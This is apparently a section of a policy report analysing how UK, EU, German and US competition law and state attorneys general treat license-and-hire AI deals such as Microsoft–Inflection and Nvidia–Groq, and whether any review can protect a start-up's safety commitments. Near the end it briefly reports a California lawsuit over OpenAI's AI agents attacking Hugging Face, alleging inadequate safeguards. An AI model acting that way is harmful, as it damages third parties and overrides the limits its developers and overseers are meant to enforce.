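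Microsoft's internal documents supported this conclusion. In them, Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals but seldom mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no evidence that Microsoft had changed its plans in response to Inflection's. The potential business customers the CMA contacted also saw nothing that made Inflection's offer stand out.

The CMA also considered whether Inflection might have become a stronger competitor later. The CMA can object to the loss of future competition without proving that a start-up's new products would have succeeded. It accepted that Inflection had a talented team and respected leaders, but found that the company was no more innovative than its rivals and would have struggled to carry out its plans.

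The CMA could consistently count the team as a valuable business and still decide it did not need protecting, because a business can change hands without customers losing much. But the CMA judged the team largely by Pi's record. It did not analyze competition for AI researchers, or whether Microsoft was hoarding the team to keep it from a rival. One witness, whose name the CMA redacted, said that other teams were equally capable, which would give Microsoft less reason to hoard this one.

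The CMA's reasoning on what counts as a merger also remains untested. At this early stage of an inquiry, the CMA only has to conclude that a merger "is or may be" involved. Microsoft had little reason to appeal a decision that cleared its deal, so no court considered whether hiring Inflection's team amounted to acquiring an enterprise.

The decision mentions safety only briefly. The CMA listed it as a measure of a model's performance, alongside response time, efficient use of computing power and ease of use. Some competitors also named it, with accuracy, price and speed, as something customers might want besides emotional intelligence. The CMA did not compare the safety of Pi and Copilot or ask whether Microsoft would keep Inflection's promise of continuous testing, and its legal test, which concerned competition, did not require it to. The clearance is therefore not evidence that Microsoft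 would keep the promise.

### The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began looking into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, less than three weeks after Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive. After 15 months of preliminary work, the CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that the partnership did not qualify for merger review. It reached that decision in March 2025, the day after formally opening the inquiry, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

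UK law recognizes three levels of control. "Material influence" is the ability to affect a company's policy, "de facto control" is the ability to determine it in practice, and a "controlling interest" is full legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the time limit for reviewing that change had long passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

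The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" as OpenAI's largest investor, its main supplier of computing power and the holder of an exclusive license. But OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding new investors and working with Microsoft's competitors, and during the investigation it gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, raises the possibility that the companies changed some of their terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA may have reduced Microsoft's influence without having the power to review the partnership.

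The CMA considered Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman after giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff had organized their own petition. It found that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new directors and that Microsoft's views were not decisive. Satya Nadella later testified that he had vetoed some candidates, which suggests a somewhat larger role, although vetoing board candidates does not amount to controlling a company.

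The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns. Its conclusion also fits poorly with the Inflection decision. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was enough to bring the small Inflection deal under review, but the CMA could no longer review that influence itself.

If most of OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft in 2023, the CMA could probably have treated the move as an acquisition of OpenAI's activities, as it did with Inflection. But an offer of jobs is not an acquisition, even if it persuades a board to back down. The CMA also looks for control over a company's commercial policy, meaning its strategy and its behavior in the market. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research, safety work and products, but the CMA did not examine whether the partnership with Microsoft had weakened OpenAI's charter.

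Other AI partnerships also fell outside merger review. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, according to the law firm Weil. In 2024, the CMA also concluded that it could not review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

### The European Commission and the Illumina judgment

EU merger law applies to a "concentration", a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. In September 2024 the European Commission said Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a concentration, because the agreements gave Microsoft what it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. But the Commission can normally review a concentration only if the companies' turnover exceeds certain thresholds, and Inflection's turnover was too low.

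Member states can also refer a deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging them to refer deals they could not review under their own laws. Seven member states later asked it to examine the Inflection deal.

The EU's Court of Justice ended this kind of referral on September 3, 2024, the day before the CMA cleared the deal. It held that a member state with no power to review a deal under its own law can't refer it to the Commission, reasoning that companies must be able to tell in advance which authorities they have to notify. The case concerned Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, which had bought Grail, the developer of a blood test for cancer. Grail had no revenue in the EU, but the Commission reviewed the purchase after several member states referred it. The Commission then prohibited the purchase and fined Illumina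 €432 million for completing it before the review ended.

The seven member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision on Inflection. Its view that the deal was a concentration therefore appears only in a short public statement, which Microsoft had no occasion to challenge.

Some member states, including Italy and Denmark, can call in deals below their usual thresholds and can still refer them to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips among tasks. The Commission cleared the purchase, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. The purchase was an ordinary acquisition, but a member state could use the same route for a license-and-hire deal that counts as a merger under its own law.

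Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" must tell it about planned concentrations in the digital sector, whatever their size. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are gatekeepers, but Nvidia is not. If the Commission continues to treat deals like Microsoft's with Inflection as concentrations, those four companies would have to report them in advance. They would not need permission to close the deals, but the information could help a member state decide whether to refer a deal to the Commission.

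### Germany's price threshold

Germany can review some mergers even when the start-up has almost no revenue, provided the price exceeds €400 million and the start-up has substantial operations in Germany. The reported $650 million for Inflection was worth about €600 million at the time.

In November 2024 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that Microsoft's deal to hire almost all of Inflection's staff and license its technology amounted to a merger. But Inflection had too little activity in Germany for the authority to review the deal.

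A price threshold suits license-and-hire deals better than a turnover threshold, because incumbents pay large sums for companies that may earn very little. An incumbent could still argue that the start-up had few German users, or that pay for the staff it hires away should not count toward the price.

### New EU guidelines

The Commission adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026, after publishing a draft in April. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from the start of 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026).

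The guidelines cover "killer acquisitions" for the first time. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) describes these as takeovers in which the buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is developing. License-and-hire deals fit this description imperfectly, because the incumbent usually leaves the product with the start-up, where it may decline without the people who made it. The guidelines also contain an "Innovation Shield", meant to reassure companies and investors about harmless mergers involving innovative start-ups.

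The draft guidelines change how the Commission assesses mergers, but not which mergers it can review. Announcing them, Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera said, "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). The turnover thresholds and the Illumina judgment therefore still apply, and the Commission could review a deal like Inflection's only if a member state with jurisdiction over the deal referred it.

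### Changes to the UK tests

In January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 introduced new size tests for deciding which deals qualify for review in the UK. A deal needs to meet only one of them.

| Test | When the CMA reviewed Inflection | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | The acquired business has UK turnover above £70 million | The threshold is £100 million |
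| Share of supply | The businesses together supply at least 25% of a product in the UK, and the deal adds to their share | As before, but at least one business must also have UK turnover above £10 million |
| Large company with a UK target | No such test | One business has at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a connection to the UK |

The new third test makes it easier for the CMA to review deals by incumbents. The two businesses don't have to supply the same product, so the CMA could review Google's deal with a coding start-up because of Google's large share of online search, if the start-up had UK customers. Microsoft's deal with Inflection would probably have qualified for review under this test even if Pi had added nothing to Microsoft's share of chatbot visits.

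The same act lets the CMA give "strategic market status" to firms with lasting power in a digital market, as it did with Google in 2025. These firms must report some acquisitions before closing them. The duty applies when a firm's holding of shares or votes in a business connected to the UK reaches certain levels, starting at 15%. A license-and-hire deal without a purchase of shares doesn't trigger it, even if nearly all of the start-up's staff leave.

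In early 2026 the UK government consulted on making the CMA's powers more predictable by defining more tightly how it may measure share of supply and what counts as material influence. The CMA relied on its discretion over both in the Inflection case, when it measured supply by website visits and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. Depending on how Parliament words the new definitions, the CMA could find it harder to review a similar deal.

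## How US antitrust law and agencies have treated the deals

US authorities have looked into at least four license-and-hire deals since 2024 but are not known to have blocked, undone or penalized any of them. Under US law, the duty to report a deal is separate from whether the deal is lawful. Companies can break the law by failing to report an acquisition that does no harm to competition, and an acquisition they had no duty to report can still be illegal.

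### What companies have to report

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of a large acquisition, then wait 30 days before closing, according to Thompson Hine's *FTC Announces Annual Adjustment to HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026*. The agencies use that time to decide whether to investigate further, and they can extend the wait by asking for more information.

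The duty to file depends on what the buyer will hold after the deal. A deal may be reportable if the buyer will hold more than $133.9 million of voting securities, assets, and interests in businesses that are not corporations, such as partnerships, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds Announced* (2026). That threshold took effect on February 17, 2026. When Nvidia and Groq announced their deal in December 2025, the threshold was $126.4 million, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (2026).

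The main license-and-hire deals were above the size threshold for review but escaped it because of what the incumbents bought. Even the $650 million that Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection was more than five times the threshold at the time. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the FTC office that administers the HSR rules has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, whatever its price. Hiring people is not reportable either, however important they are to the company they leave.

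If a start-up grants an incumbent an exclusive license to make, use and sell a product under its patents, the FTC treats the license as the transfer of an asset, because the start-up can no longer do those things itself. A start-up that grants a non-exclusive license keeps the legal right to do everything it could do before, though it may not be able to in practice.

This distinction works well for ordinary licensing, where the owner keeps the engineers who know how to use the technology. It works less well when those engineers move to the licensee. Warren and Blumenthal argued in their letter to Nvidia that Groq's technology would be worth less to other licensees because the people who would have improved it had gone to Nvidia. HSF Kramer accepts that a license can be non-exclusive in name only, for instance if the start-up dissolves after granting it, but Groq is still in business.

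Buying shares can trigger the duty to file only if the shares carry voting rights. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI reportedly carried none. Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside would be large enough to require a filing if those shares carry voting rights, unless Nvidia qualifies for the exemption for passive investors holding 10% or less.

### The rule against avoiding a report

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid the HSR Act's filing requirements. They apply the act to the substance of the deal instead.

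The agencies have seldom used the rule. In 1988 they acted against several investors who had arranged for an investment bank to buy shares that the investors could later take over. The investors' own holdings stayed below the threshold, but the government argued that the bank was buying on their behalf. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000.

The best-known recent case concerned Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016, which left no time to file and wait. It sold the subsidiary's voting shares to a newly created company for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to acquire the rest. Neither purchase was reportable by itself. Canon filed later and exercised its options in December, after the agencies cleared the acquisition. The agencies alleged that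 Canon had in substance bought the subsidiary in March, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million.

In a post on its website about the case, the FTC said that in applying the rule it looks at why the companies chose the structure and whether the benefit they wanted came from avoiding or delaying a filing. A legitimate business reason does not excuse avoiding or delaying one. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want quick payment, but it got the money quickly only because Canon didn't wait for clearance. A tax saving unrelated to the filing would have been acceptable.

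However, companies that structure a deal to avoid review break the rule only if the deal is in substance one that they had to report. An investor who buys just less than the threshold to escape review does not violate the HSR Act, because the purchase really is below the threshold.

In license-and-hire deals, a motive to avoid the filing may not be hard to prove. Hutchinson and American Action Forum both describe speed as an advantage of these deals. If a deal is fast because it has no waiting period, the FTC's reasoning about Toshiba suggests that wanting speed amounts to wanting to avoid the filing. An incumbent would do better to cite a benefit unrelated to timing, such as not taking on the start-up's liabilities.

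The agencies would find it harder to prove what Nvidia's deal with Groq was in substance. If it was only a non-exclusive license and a set of job offers, Nvidia had nothing to report, so the agencies would need to show that it was the purchase of a business. Nvidia's accounts provide some evidence of that, since the company recorded most of the price as goodwill. Nvidia also listed nearly $4 billion that it still owed as "accrued purchase consideration" in its quarterly report for the period to April 26, 2026, with a note that the sum related to Groq's "non-exclusive license agreement" (NVIDIA, 2026). But accounting rules and the HSR Act define acquisitions for different purposes, and a court could accept both descriptions.

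HSF Kramer thinks the rule shouldn't normally apply to these deals. In the earlier cases, someone held shares on the real buyer's behalf, or the buyer paid nearly the full price before making a planned filing, or ownership shifted again once the agencies had cleared the deal. Nobody is holding Groq for Nvidia, and no later step will give Nvidia the company. The firm concludes that a deal with real economic consequences should not count as avoidance without some sign of subterfuge, just as people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax.

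That is a fair reading of the precedents, but they are weak because the companies and investors involved settled. The cases show which schemes the agencies chose to challenge, but not which ones a court would find illegal.

### How Section 7 treats future competition

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", whether or not the companies had to report them. The ban applies even if the buyer doesn't gain control. In 1957 the Supreme Court applied the section to the chemical company du Pont's 23% stake in General Motors. Under Section 7 the government has to prove that Nvidia acquired stock or assets, which is easier to prove than control. The Next Web is therefore only partly right when it suggests that the government will struggle against Nvidia because a non-exclusive license doesn't transfer control.

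The government would also have to prove that a deal is likely to affect competition, which is hard if the start-up has almost no sales to measure. An article from the National Association of Attorneys General reviews the relevant court decisions.

In *Brown Shoe* (1962), a case about a shoe manufacturer's merger with a chain of shoe stores, the Supreme Court explained that Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". Congress wanted authorities to be able to stop a loss of competition before a market became concentrated. The government therefore doesn't have to prove that a start-up would have succeeded.

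In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed the acquisition of a coal producer whose past output overstated its strength as a competitor. The company had used up much of its coal or promised it to customers under long contracts, so it had little left to compete with. The association's article applies the same reasoning to companies whose past sales understate their future strength. A court could then consider a start-up's engineers, research and product plans as well as its revenue. But incumbents can also use the original argument. Microsoft could have told a US court that Inflection was struggling to attract users and money, as the UK authority found.

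The 2023 *Illumina* decision is the most useful for AI labs that haven't released a product. It concerned Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail, which the European Commission had also tried to stop. A US appeals court accepted that there was a market for the "research, development, and commercialization" of tests that detect many cancers early, although only one company had begun selling one. Competition to develop a product could therefore count before customers had competing products to choose from. The court still sent the case back to the FTC because it thought the agency had set too high a standard for Illumina's promise to keep supplying Grail's rivals. Illumina later divested Grail.

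Under *Baker Hughes*, a 1990 appeals court decision, companies can answer the government's predictions with evidence that market shares are a poor guide to what will happen. They need more evidence if the government's initial case is strong. In a license-and-hire case, much of the argument would probably be about what the start-up would have done if its team had stayed.

That argument becomes harder for the government as time passes. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which were six or more years old by then. Its striking evidence included a message in which Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote that "what we're really buying is time". The agency lost at trial because the judge found that Meta's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube, so the market was wider than the FTC claimed. The lawsuit alleged monopolization rather than a breach of Section 7,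 but a late challenge to an AI deal would face the same difficulty. It would probably face it sooner, because AI products change faster than social networks did.

None of these decisions would let a court block a deal because a start-up's safety promises might lapse, since Section 7 protects competition. A safety argument would come closest to succeeding if customers chose between labs partly on safety and the deal removed one of those choices. This is an inference from how courts treat product quality, and no US authority is known to have made the argument against a license-and-hire deal.

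### Whether a team of employees is an asset

Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies to a deal only if the incumbent acquires stock or assets, and the Act doesn't define "assets". In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court in New York held that a company can acquire an asset by taking a license to it. That license was exclusive, so the case doesn't settle whether a non-exclusive license also counts. The FTC's position on non-exclusive licenses doesn't settle this either, because it concerns filings under the HSR Act, and a court deciding a Section 7 case wouldn't have to follow it.

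Employees are harder to classify as assets because a start-up doesn't own its engineers, and they can leave the incumbent whenever their contracts allow. No US court is known to have held that hiring a team amounts to acquiring an asset. The UK authority could treat Inflection's team as part of a business because UK law refers to a business's "activities", a broader term than "assets".

The commercial facts support a broad reading of "asset". Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, quotes Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook bought companies "to get excellent people". An incumbent that gets a license, a waiver of legal claims and most of a team together has acquired a working research operation, and the government could argue that this operation is the asset. Incumbents would reply that such a rule has no obvious limit, because if hiring 90 people from a lab is an acquisition, hiring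 20 might be one too.

The government could avoid the problem by relying on the Sherman Act, which bans both agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and the use of improper means to gain or keep a monopoly. Neither ban requires an acquisition. In *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), a federal appeals court recognized that hiring can be unlawful if a company hires talented people to keep them from a competitor rather than to use them. This closely matches talent hoarding in Benkert and colleagues' model. Such a claim would be hard to prove against Nvidia, which announced a processor based on Groq's technology within three months of the deal.

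### Inquiries from 2024 and 2025

The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 to find out whether the companies had structured it to avoid review. That July, Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department about Amazon's deal with Adept, and the FTC began an informal inquiry. The U.S. Senate letter of February 2026 mentions both inquiries but gives no outcome for either, and the FTC has not announced one. Agencies often close inquiries without a public statement, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean the FTC approved of the deals.

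In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The study used the agency's power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information from companies for research, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. Staff found that the large companies received rights such as a share of revenue and a say in some decisions, and that the labs committed to spending much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Staff warned that the partnerships might lock in the dominance of large technology companies.

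The study did not find that any of the partnerships was illegal, and it did not examine license-and-hire deals as a group. The senators argue that the deals with Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq share many features with the partnerships in the study. The study matters here mainly because it showed that the FTC can obtain private contract terms without first opening a case.

In August 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Covariant, a start-up that develops AI for robots, along with about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its models. The *Washington Post* later reported that a whistleblower had filed a complaint with federal regulators, alleging that Amazon designed the deal to avoid antitrust review. According to the complaint, Amazon was paying about $400 million, and the terms restricted Covariant's freedom to license its technology to others. If that is accurate, it matters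 for the reporting duty, because a license that keeps the owner from dealing with anyone else resembles an exclusive one. No agency is known to have acted on the complaint.

Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid scrutiny and whether it had broken antitrust law. In February 2026, the senators described that inquiry as still open. Character.AI stopped building its own large models after the deal, so even if the department finds a violation, it may be unable to restore the company as a competitor in that field.

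### Officials and senators in 2026

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg on January 16, 2026 that the agency was starting to examine these deals. According to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, he stressed that the HSR Act covers acquisitions of "assets or stock" and that no single rule could determine when hiring a team becomes such an acquisition. He said the FTC might publish guidance but doubted that a formal rule was the best solution. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) mentions another Section 6(b) study as a possible next step. The FTC is not known to have issued guidance or started such a study since.

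On February 4, Warren, Wyden and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to both agencies about Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq. They called the deals "de facto mergers" and urged the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law.

The senators also quoted Rule 801.90, but they replaced its reference to "the act" with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule sound broader than it is. The rule lets the agencies look past a deal's form to decide whether the companies had to report it under the HSR Act, but it doesn't help them prove that the deal reduced competition or that a team is an asset under Section 7.

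The Justice Department's view seemed to harden in March. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its Antitrust Division, said that conduct that appeared designed to avoid the review process was "more of a red flag" than taking part in it (Godoy, 2026, *Acquihires, often used by Big Tech, are a ‘red flag’*). He encouraged companies to file because the department could then quickly clear deals that raised no concerns.

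The next day Warren and Blumenthal sent their letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They asked why Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff instead of buying the company, and whether it had wanted to avoid scrutiny. They also asked what share of Groq's workforce Nvidia had hired, which rights it had licensed, and whether Groq would keep licensing its chip designs to others. They requested answers by April 3.

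The most concrete evidence of harm in Warren and Blumenthal's letter concerns OpenAI, which had reportedly been considering Groq's chips for some of its work. The talks ended after Nvidia announced its deal with Groq, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of capacity from Nvidia. The senators put Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data center processors at about 90%. If a major customer lost an alternative to such a dominant supplier, a court might well take the deal's effect on competition seriously. But OpenAI could have had other reasons for choosing Nvidia.

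Catenaa's *Nvidia $20bn Deal With Groq to Be Probed by Senate* reports that an Nvidia spokesperson denied the company had bought Groq and called Groq "a separate and independent business". A letter from individual senators is a request, so Nvidia had no legal duty to answer it.

The senators wrote about prices, innovation and, in the letter to Nvidia, competition with China, but they did not ask what had happened to any start-up's safety commitments.

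### The investigation of Nvidia and Groq

On September 9, 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The investigation began soon after the companies announced the deal, and the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). PYMNTS noted that the department had not reached a conclusion when the *Times* report appeared. No result had become public by early December.

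The Next Web argues that Nvidia's deal with Poolside makes it harder to present the Groq deal as an isolated commercial decision. Nvidia had also used a similar structure with Enfabrica. This pattern is useful evidence of motive, but weaker evidence that any of the deals was in substance a reportable acquisition, because signing several non-exclusive licenses doesn't make any of them more reportable. The investigation had been under way for months when Nvidia signed with Poolside in August, so Nvidia evidently kept using the structure despite it.

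Assefi's comments may no longer be a good guide to what the department will do. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, took over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division in mid-2026, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

### What a penalty would cost Nvidia

The maximum penalty for violating the HSR Act is $53,088 for each day of the violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The government normally raises the figure every January to match inflation, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from collecting price data for October 2025 (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

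Nvidia has not published the exact date on which the Groq deal closed. If it closed on December 24, 2025, the day of the announcement, 346 days had passed by December 5, 2026. The maximum penalty would then be

346 × $53,088 = $18,368,448

or about $18.4 million. The deal must have closed by January 25, 2026, because Nvidia's accounts for the year ending that day include it. The government could also seek a penalty from each company, as it did from Canon and Toshiba.

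| Assumption | Days to December 5, 2026 | Maximum penalty | Share of $17 billion price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed December 24, 2025; Nvidia alone pays | 346 | $18.4 million | 0.11% |
| Closed January 25, 2026; Nvidia alone pays | 314 | $16.7 million | 0.10% |
| Closed December 24, 2025; Nvidia and Groq both pay | 346 | $36.7 million | 0.22% |

Nvidia's own penalty would be about 0.09% of the $20 billion price that the senators cite. At the current rate, the violation would have to last nearly nine years for the penalty to reach 1% of $17 billion. The nearly $4 billion that Nvidia still owed Groq grew by $36 million in the three months to April 26, 2026, probably because of interest. That increase is about twice the maximum penalty for the whole period since the announcement.

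These are upper limits that apply only if Nvidia had a duty to report the deal, and settlements can be much lower. A penalty of this size would hardly deter a company that expected the waiting period to delay its work by months or end in a lawsuit. A public finding that the structure was unlawful might matter more, because it would put every similar deal at risk.

Reuters reports, again citing the *Times*, that the Justice Department is unlikely to try to undo the deal. Reuters gives no reason, but undoing it would be difficult in practice. A court could cancel a license or order Nvidia to release engineers from restrictive contracts, but it couldn't make them return to Groq or forget what they have learned at Nvidia.

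## What kind of review could protect a safety commitment

A review can protect a safety commitment from a license-and-hire deal only if it covers the deal, allows the reviewer to consider safety, and leads to a remedy that binds the incumbent. No existing review reliably does all three. Merger authorities can review some of these deals but must find harm to competition before they can intervene. State attorneys general can act on safety, but a team's change of employer does not by itself give them grounds to do so. Private contracts could meet all three conditions if someone wrote the right terms before the incumbent made its offer.

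### Merger control, with safety as product quality

The UK's review of Inflection showed that merger control can cover a license-and-hire deal. Safety could enter such a review as a form of product quality, since authorities already object to mergers that would leave customers with worse products at the same price. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission treated privacy as something professional networks compete on.

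An invented example shows how a deal could reduce safety by reducing competition. An incumbent has 1,000 business customers, each worth $100 a year in profit, and could save $8,000 a year by dropping a safety test. If it did, 100 customers would move to a start-up that still runs the test, costing the incumbent $10,000 a year, so it keeps testing. Then it hires the start-up's team, and the start-up's product declines. Now only 60 customers would leave, costing the incumbent $6,000 a year, so it would gain by dropping the test. A merger authority could object to such a deal under its ordinary legal standard.

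The main objection is that this stretches antitrust law, because a loose idea of quality could let competition officials block deals they dislike for other reasons. The reply is that antitrust review already considers quality, and that officials who can't test AI models themselves can consult experts, as they do when drug companies merge.

That reply is convincing for safety that customers want for themselves, such as protection from data leaks. It fails for the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because most of the possible victims aren't customers. If no customer would leave because a company stopped testing for that risk, competition wasn't protecting the test before the deal, and a merger authority has no such protection to preserve.

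Incumbents can use the quality argument too. The National Association of Attorneys General lists possible benefits of these deals, including bringing technology to market and giving start-ups resources they couldn't get alone. An incumbent could add that a start-up's safety researchers will improve a product with many more users.

Merger remedies can include promises about conduct. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in 2020 after Google promised that for ten years it would not use Fitbit users' health data for advertising, and that a trustee would monitor its compliance. The Commission was concerned about Google's strength in advertising rather than privacy for its own sake. An authority could similarly require an incumbent to keep running a start-up's safety tests, but only to repair a loss of competition.

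The UK has a way around this limit. Ministers can intervene in a merger on public interest grounds listed in the Enterprise Act, and they can add grounds with Parliament's approval. They added financial stability in 2008 and public health emergencies in 2020. They could add AI safety too, but such a ground can also be used to approve a merger. Ministers used the financial stability ground to let Lloyds TSB buy the failing bank HBOS despite concerns about competition. A safety ground could likewise help an incumbent that presented itself as the safer owner of a rival's technology.

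### The attorneys general and OpenAI

State attorneys general have obtained the most detailed safety conditions on any AI company's structure. They could because OpenAI was a nonprofit that wanted to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

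OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit as a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not for Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan. Delaware reviewed the restructuring for a year in coordination with California and hired an outside financial adviser. The nonprofit kept control of the business and of the committee that can halt a release. The business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

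California's conditions are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The table shows which of the two states' conditions might apply if most of OpenAI's staff moved to an incumbent that took a non-exclusive license.

| Condition | What triggers it | Would the move count? |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's written approval (California) | A sale of the business's material assets, or a "Deemed Liquidation Event" | Probably not, since OpenAI would still own its technology |
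| 21 days' notice to the attorney general (California) | The nonprofit is about to consent to a change of control, a change of mission, weaker rights for itself, or a headquarters outside California | No |
| Advance notice about the safety committee (California) | A material change to the committee's authority | No, even if the people who support the committee left |
| Advance notice to the attorney general (Delaware) | "Significant changes in corporate governance" | Only if the directors or their powers changed too |

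Other documents define a "Deemed Liquidation Event", so the first answer could change if the definition covers license-and-hire deals. Another clause made California's decision not to object to OpenAI's restructuring depend on no material change to the company's business or operations. A mass departure would be such a change, but the clause concerned the information California relied on when it made that decision, so applying it to later resignations would be difficult.

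The memorandum binds the nonprofit and, through it, the companies it controls, but not Microsoft, other licensees or departing employees. Microsoft could continue much of the work under its existing license. The safety committee could still halt OpenAI's releases, but OpenAI would have few employees left to develop them.

California might still learn of a move early, because OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and the company must provide timely information about its operations. If a deal did require 21 days' notice, the state could also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, which partly addresses the worry that officials lack technical knowledge. Both states reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI doesn't meet the conditions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

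Critics doubt that the conditions protect much even without a mass departure. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, though the outcome supports Weissman's point. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year, finds that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the business's board and that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years. The memorandum sets no minimum number of safety staff, so closing a team doesn't by itself require notice.

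The same powers would not have applied to the main license-and-hire deals, because none of the start-ups is known to have been under a nonprofit's control. Attorneys general can also enforce Section 7, but they may learn of these deals only from the press. Washington and Colorado require companies to send the state copies of certain federal premerger filings, but this doesn't help when there is no federal filing.

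Laws on business conduct apply more widely. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI's nonprofit and its business of public nuisance and unfair competition. It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own policies and misled the public about its precautions. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that, according to the spokesperson, every major lab has identified.

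California could bring similar claims against an incumbent regardless of what the company had promised, and a court could order the company to change how it tests models. But the state would normally need evidence of dangerous or misleading conduct, which can be hard to get. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

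### AI statutes with a notice rule

Frontier AI statutes don't currently require a developer to report that its safety team has left or that another company has its model. A state could add such a duty, which would fit the statutes' safety purpose. No state is known to have proposed one, so the version below is an inference from laws in other fields.

US nuclear regulations set minimum numbers of licensed operators for power plants, and nobody may transfer a plant's license without the regulator's written consent. Listed companies must report the departure of certain senior officers within four business days. An AI statute could borrow from both by requiring a developer to notify the state when one company hires a third of its technical or safety staff within 90 days, or when it gives another developer its model weights or the software it uses to build models. The notice would list the developer's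 safety commitments and name who will carry out each one.

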